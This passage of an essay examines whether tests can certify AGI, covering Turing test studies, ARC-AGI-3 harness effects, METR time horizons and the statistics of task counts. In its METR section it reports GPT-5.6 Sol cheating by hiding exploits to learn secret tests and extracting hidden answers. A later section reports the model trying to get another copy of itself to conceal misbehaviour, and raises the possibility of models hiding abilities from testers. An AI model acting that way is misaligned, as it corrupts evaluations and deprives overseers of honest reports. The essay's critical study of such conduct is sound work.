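Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits explain the earlier passes, but game length made no significant difference to accuracy in their own trials. When Jones and Bergen extended their games to 15 minutes, GPT-5 still passed; interrogators identified it in 41% of games. The model and its instructions may matter more than the time limit. Temtsin and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo, which is older than GPT-4.5, and told it to write formally and in no more than two sentences.

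A Finnish experiment also suggests that time limits don't explain judges' mistakes. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected GPT-5.2 to fail because models have seen much less Finnish than English. They let the model write its own role instructions, and the games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and 3 were unsure. Judgments based on language were wrong more often than right, mostly because judges took slang as a sign of a human writer. The result therefore depends partly on what judges believe about machines.

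Segersven and Henttonen counted the result as a pass because it didn't differ significantly from chance. But with only 36 judges, the data are also consistent with people being able to spot the machine about two-thirds of the time. This rule makes smaller experiments easier to pass, and almost any chatbot would pass with three judges.

Passing the Turing test shows that a system can imitate a person in conversation, but not that it could do that person's job. An AGI could also fail the test if it always admitted to being a machine.

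### Why a high benchmark score isn't proof

Benchmarks usually avoid fallible judges by using tasks whose answers a computer can check. But they often saturate, meaning that the best systems score so high that the test can no longer distinguish between them. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

Leaked answers make a system look better than it is. Suppose 30% of a test's questions appeared in a model's training data. If the model answers all of those correctly and 60% of the others, it scores 72%, but it would score only 60% on new questions. Keeping questions secret reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a company that runs its own model can usually see the questions as they pass through its servers.

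Faulty tasks can make a capable system's score too low. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect system scores 95%, and a system that scores 99% has probably had access to the key. Errors like these hardly affect a comparison between scores of 30% and 50%, but they matter much more near the top of the scale, where a system claimed to be AGI would presumably score.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. To play them, a model needs a harness, a program that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize published scores for GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the same day. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

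| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On ARC-AGI-3, the choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and reasoning turned off than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The benchmark is also saturated with the adapter, where scores are so close together that it can barely distinguish the reasoning settings.

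There is a good case for each harness. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning arguably gives it a handicap that people don't have. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model got past the first level with the official harness. With OpenAI's own harness, which kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

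ARC Prize replies that a shared, minimal harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. It now publishes scores from both harnesses, which seems right because the two scores measure different things. Anyone who claims that a system is AGI should therefore say which harness and tools it includes.

Mixing scores from different harnesses leads to false comparisons. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The news site TNW, which had published the comparison, corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

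ARC Prize also misjudged which ability would separate people from machines. It expected that AI might need many more actions than people, even in games it solved. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. That baseline came from about 500 members of the public and counts only the players who finished each level. If expert test designers can be wrong about which abilities will remain uniquely human, passing any one test of such an ability is weak evidence of AGI.

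### Time horizons have outgrown their tasks

METR's time horizon has no maximum score, so it might seem immune to saturation. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve for each AI model that relates the length of a task to the chance of success. A simple form of the curve is

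$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

To find *h*, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. In January, METR roughly doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, but only to 31 out of 228 (METR, 2026). The Decoder reports that just five are designed to take 16 hours or more. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable.

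The uncertainty is already large below that level. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The results also depend more on the analysis as models complete more of the available tasks. Correcting a single modeling mistake in March lowered METR's estimates for recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

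Cheating affected the results for GPT-5.6 Sol even more. METR (2026) caught the model hiding exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
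| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense because finding an answer key isn't the skill the tasks measure. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so the rule may underestimate its ability. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

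Even an exact 50% time horizon wouldn't show that a system was AGI, because few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. If *β* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours and a 99% horizon of about 7 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

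Horizons also vary by subject. METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software tasks, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

The human times are uncertain too. METR's testers lack the background knowledge of people who do the same work every day, so their times probably overstate how long an expert would need. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues, more harshly, that METR relied on contrived tasks and a very small, biased sample of people, and concludes that its benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace workers. That conclusion goes too far, because a model that completes longer tasks in the same set has clearly improved at something. But his objections do apply to treating the horizon as a measure of general ability.

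METR responded to some of these problems in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A test with only tasks that a computer can mark would have missed both weaknesses.

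### How many tasks would be enough?

Suppose a system completes *n* independent tasks without failing any. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that a system fails less than 1% of the time takes 300 tasks without a failure. A perfect score on 30 tasks is consistent with a failure rate of up to 10%.

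Comparing the system with people requires experts to do the same tasks. If each task takes an expert 40 hours at $100 an hour, 300 tasks cost $1.2 million for one occupation. For 900 occupations, roughly the number listed in US government statistics, the total is about $1.1 billion and 5,400 years of full-time work. That is a huge amount for a benchmark, but it's less than two of the large training runs in the earlier example would cost. The human results can be reused as long as the tasks stay secret.

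But requiring a perfect record in every occupation would be a mistake. A system that fails only one task in a thousand has a 74% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure. Its chance of doing so in all 900 occupations is practically zero. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would have to fail no more than about one task in five million, which no human professional could match. A sensible test has to allow some failures, which means it needs more tasks.

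A fair test would measure whether the system fails more often than people do. Suppose professionals fail 10% of the tasks and the system is equally good. To have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the system's failure rate is no more than two percentage points higher, the test would need about 2,800 tasks. This assumes the human and AI results are independent, and using the same tasks for both could reduce the number. At $4,000 a task, the human baseline would cost about $11 million for one occupation and $10 billion for 900 occupations.

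All these figures assume that the tasks are independent. If the 300 tasks come in 30 groups of ten near-copies, they may provide little more evidence than 30 tasks. Repeating the same task has the same drawback. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Testing it six times on each of 50 tasks would show how reliable it is on those 50, but it wouldn't replace 300 different tasks.

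The tasks also have to be a random sample of the work that the claim covers. Suppose a computer can check 70% of an occupation's tasks, and a test uses only those. Even if the system fails just 1% of them, it might fail everything in the other 30%, so its overall failure rate could be as high as

$$0.7\times 1\%+0.3\times 100\%=30.7\%$$

Adding more tasks that a computer can check can never reduce this below 30%. Most AI benchmarks have this problem, since their designers choose tasks partly because they are easy to mark.

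### Can any finite test certify AGI?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no finite test could certify AGI, however many tasks it had. He writes the claim that system *A* is AGI as

$$\mathrm{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B)$$

Here 𝒯 is a set of tasks, *μ* is the probability distribution of how often each one comes up, Π is the scoring method, and *B* is the system's budget of computing, memory, time and tools. The system has to satisfy nine conditions, including learning within a task, coping with small changes to tasks and obeying constraints. The most important for his argument is breadth, which means the system may fail at most a small share *δ* of the tasks drawn from *μ*.

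Majumdar's first result is that whether a system counts as AGI depends on the mix of tasks. A system that can do all office work but no nursing passes a test made up of office tasks and fails one made up of nursing tasks. This is correct, so a claim of AGI is incomplete unless it specifies the range of tasks. Majumdar also concludes that forecasts of when AGI will arrive make no formal sense unless they specify it too. Forecasters can meet this objection by naming a set of tests, as Metaculus does.

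Majumdar next argues that AGI status is fragile. If a task that the system fails makes up a share *η* of the new mix of tasks, and *η* is larger than the tolerated failure rate *δ*, the system fails too often and no longer counts as AGI. He describes this as fragility under "arbitrarily small" changes, but the proof works only for changes larger than *δ*.

Smaller changes in the mix of tasks can raise the failure rate by no more than the size of the change. If the system fails a share *f* of the original tasks, and the new mix differs from the old one by at most *η*, its new failure rate is at most *f* + *η*. A system that fails 1% of the original tasks will still meet a 5% limit after any change of up to 4%. There is a related mistake in the proof of Majumdar's separate theorem against universal robustness. The proof treats any chance of a large drop in performance as a violation, although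 his definition explicitly tolerates a small chance of one.

Majumdar argues against finite tests by comparing two mixes of tasks. The system succeeds at everything in the first, while the second also contains a share *ε* of a task that it fails. Majumdar claims that any rule for judging the system must be wrong at least half the time for one of the mixes. But an evaluator who rejects the system as soon as that task appears is never wrong about the first mix, and is wrong about the second only if the task never comes up in *n* tasks, which has probability (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *ε* at 1% and 300 tasks, that is about 5%, the same figure as in the earlier calculation.

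No finite test can reliably separate a system that fails 4.999% of tasks from one that fails 5.001%, so a weaker version of the claim is true. Evaluators can handle this by treating results near the 5% limit as undecided. Although they can't cover every possible mix of tasks, which Majumdar's theorem allows for, they can sample tasks from the mix that a claim of AGI is about.

Majumdar's last argument uses Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. It states that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless this is true of all programs or none. He applies the theorem to AGI and concludes that no computer program can certify AGI correctly in every case. This would also rule out an AI that certifies itself.

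However, Rice's theorem applies to programs that may run forever, and his own definition limits each system to a fixed budget, which an evaluator can enforce with a clock. If the list of tasks is finite and each task has a fixed time limit, running the system on all of them gives the answer, apart from random variation that more runs can reduce. If the list is infinite, a random sample can estimate the failure rate, except again when that rate is very near the limit allowed. The guarantees for Moser and colleagues' "gate" also hold again under similar conditions.

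A test can still support a modest but useful certificate. If a system completes 300 tests without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that this version, with this harness and budget, fails less than 1% of the tasks in a stated range. If up to 4% of its future work comes from outside that range, it should still fail less than 5% overall. The certificate covers only the version tested, so a self-improving system would need a new one after every round.

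### Would people know it when they saw it?

Clune expects that "we will know it when we see it", but people who have seen GPT-6 Astra disagree about whether it is AGI. Clune could fairly reply that Astra is a borderline case and that a clearer one would convince nearly everyone. However, an agent that emerged from a simulated world would be harder to judge than Astra, which was trained on human writing and answers in human languages.

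Such an agent might have no language and a body unlike any animal's. It would then score zero on a written exam, however intelligent it was. Its behavior might look like a mistake to people who don't understand what it is trying to do. When AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, some expert commentators initially thought one of its best moves was an error. Go has clear rules and a winner, so they soon learned that the move was good. A search that keeps inventing its own tasks may not produce such a clear result.

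People may also be worse at the task than the system they are judging. METR's staff could dismiss the AI-designed evaluations with some confidence because they design evaluations for a living. If a future model designed better evaluations than theirs, they might reject some of its best work. Mathematics largely avoids this problem because a computer can check a formal proof that no person would have found, but nobody has an equivalent check for a research strategy or a political plan.

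A capable system might hide what it can do if it can tell that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR found it reassuring that these problems were easy to see, but warned that a future model that seemed better behaved might only have learned to avoid detection. A model could hide an ability from testers in the same way.

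Observers could also make the opposite mistake and overestimate an agent that has mastered only the environment it was trained in. POET's robots, for instance, encountered only hills, gaps and stumps. A more elaborate simulation could produce agents that build tools and cooperate, which observers would find far more impressive. Those agents' skill might still depend on the simulation's physics, and observers couldn't tell by watching them only inside it.

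The best reply on Clune's behalf is that a general system can learn to do things that people know how to judge. An evaluator can put the agent in an unfamiliar world, give it as long as a human newcomer would need, and measure how quickly it learns. ARC-AGI-3 already does something similar with games that require no language. People also recognized that Betty the crow was clever without agreeing on a definition of intelligence. If AGI means matching people at human tasks, evaluators don't need to recognize abilities that people lack.

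This reply is convincing for a cooperative system well past the threshold, but weaker for the first AGI in an archive of thousands of agents, because someone has to decide which agents are worth moving and teaching. Testing 10,000 agents at the Darwin Gödel Machine's price of $350 each would cost $3.5 million. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could already read, whereas an agent from a simulated world might need far more training before such a test was meaningful. The people running the search might therefore recognize AGI only long after it appeared.

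### Unseen tasks, long trials and independent replication

Tasks the system has never seen are the best starting point for a test of AGI. They are relatively cheap, give a failure rate with a known margin of error, and make leaked answers unlikely. Evaluators should fix the version of the system before anyone reveals the tasks, so that the developer can't prepare for them. But evaluators can test only what they think to include, and few could afford many tasks that take months.

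Long trials in real jobs cover more of what short tasks leave out, such as changing goals, difficult colleagues and mistakes whose effects appear weeks later. The company data that Naam uses are evidence of this kind. The statistics are similar to those for separate tasks. If 1,000 copies of a system each work for three months without a serious failure, they complete 250 years of work, which gives an upper bound of about 3/250, or 1.2%, on the rate of serious failures per year of work.

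That bound is probably too optimistic, because the copies share weaknesses. If one fails in a situation, the others are likely to fail too, so 1,000 copies provide less evidence than 1,000 different workers would. Employers also tend to give AI the jobs it does well, and people may correct its mistakes before anyone counts them. A convincing trial would assign jobs at random and record every human correction.

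Independent replication can expose errors that neither of these methods would reveal alone. The Turing test studies show its value, because a model passed easily in one experiment but judges identified a different model almost every time in another. This suggests that the result depends heavily on the model, the prompt and the judges. To replicate a claim to AGI, a second team should write its own tasks for the same range of work and build its own harness rather than rerun the same test, so that a fault in one test doesn't carry over to the other.

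The second team also has to be free to publish a negative result. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR wrote that OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

I would give the most weight to a long trial that a second team had repeated, but a self-improving system may change too fast for such a trial. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, about as long as the Darwin Gödel Machine took to produce 80 new agents. By the end of a one-year trial, nobody would still be using the version tested. Evaluators could freeze one version for the full trial and check which short tests predicted its performance. They could then use those tests on later versions, although the tests might not work for a very different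 successor.
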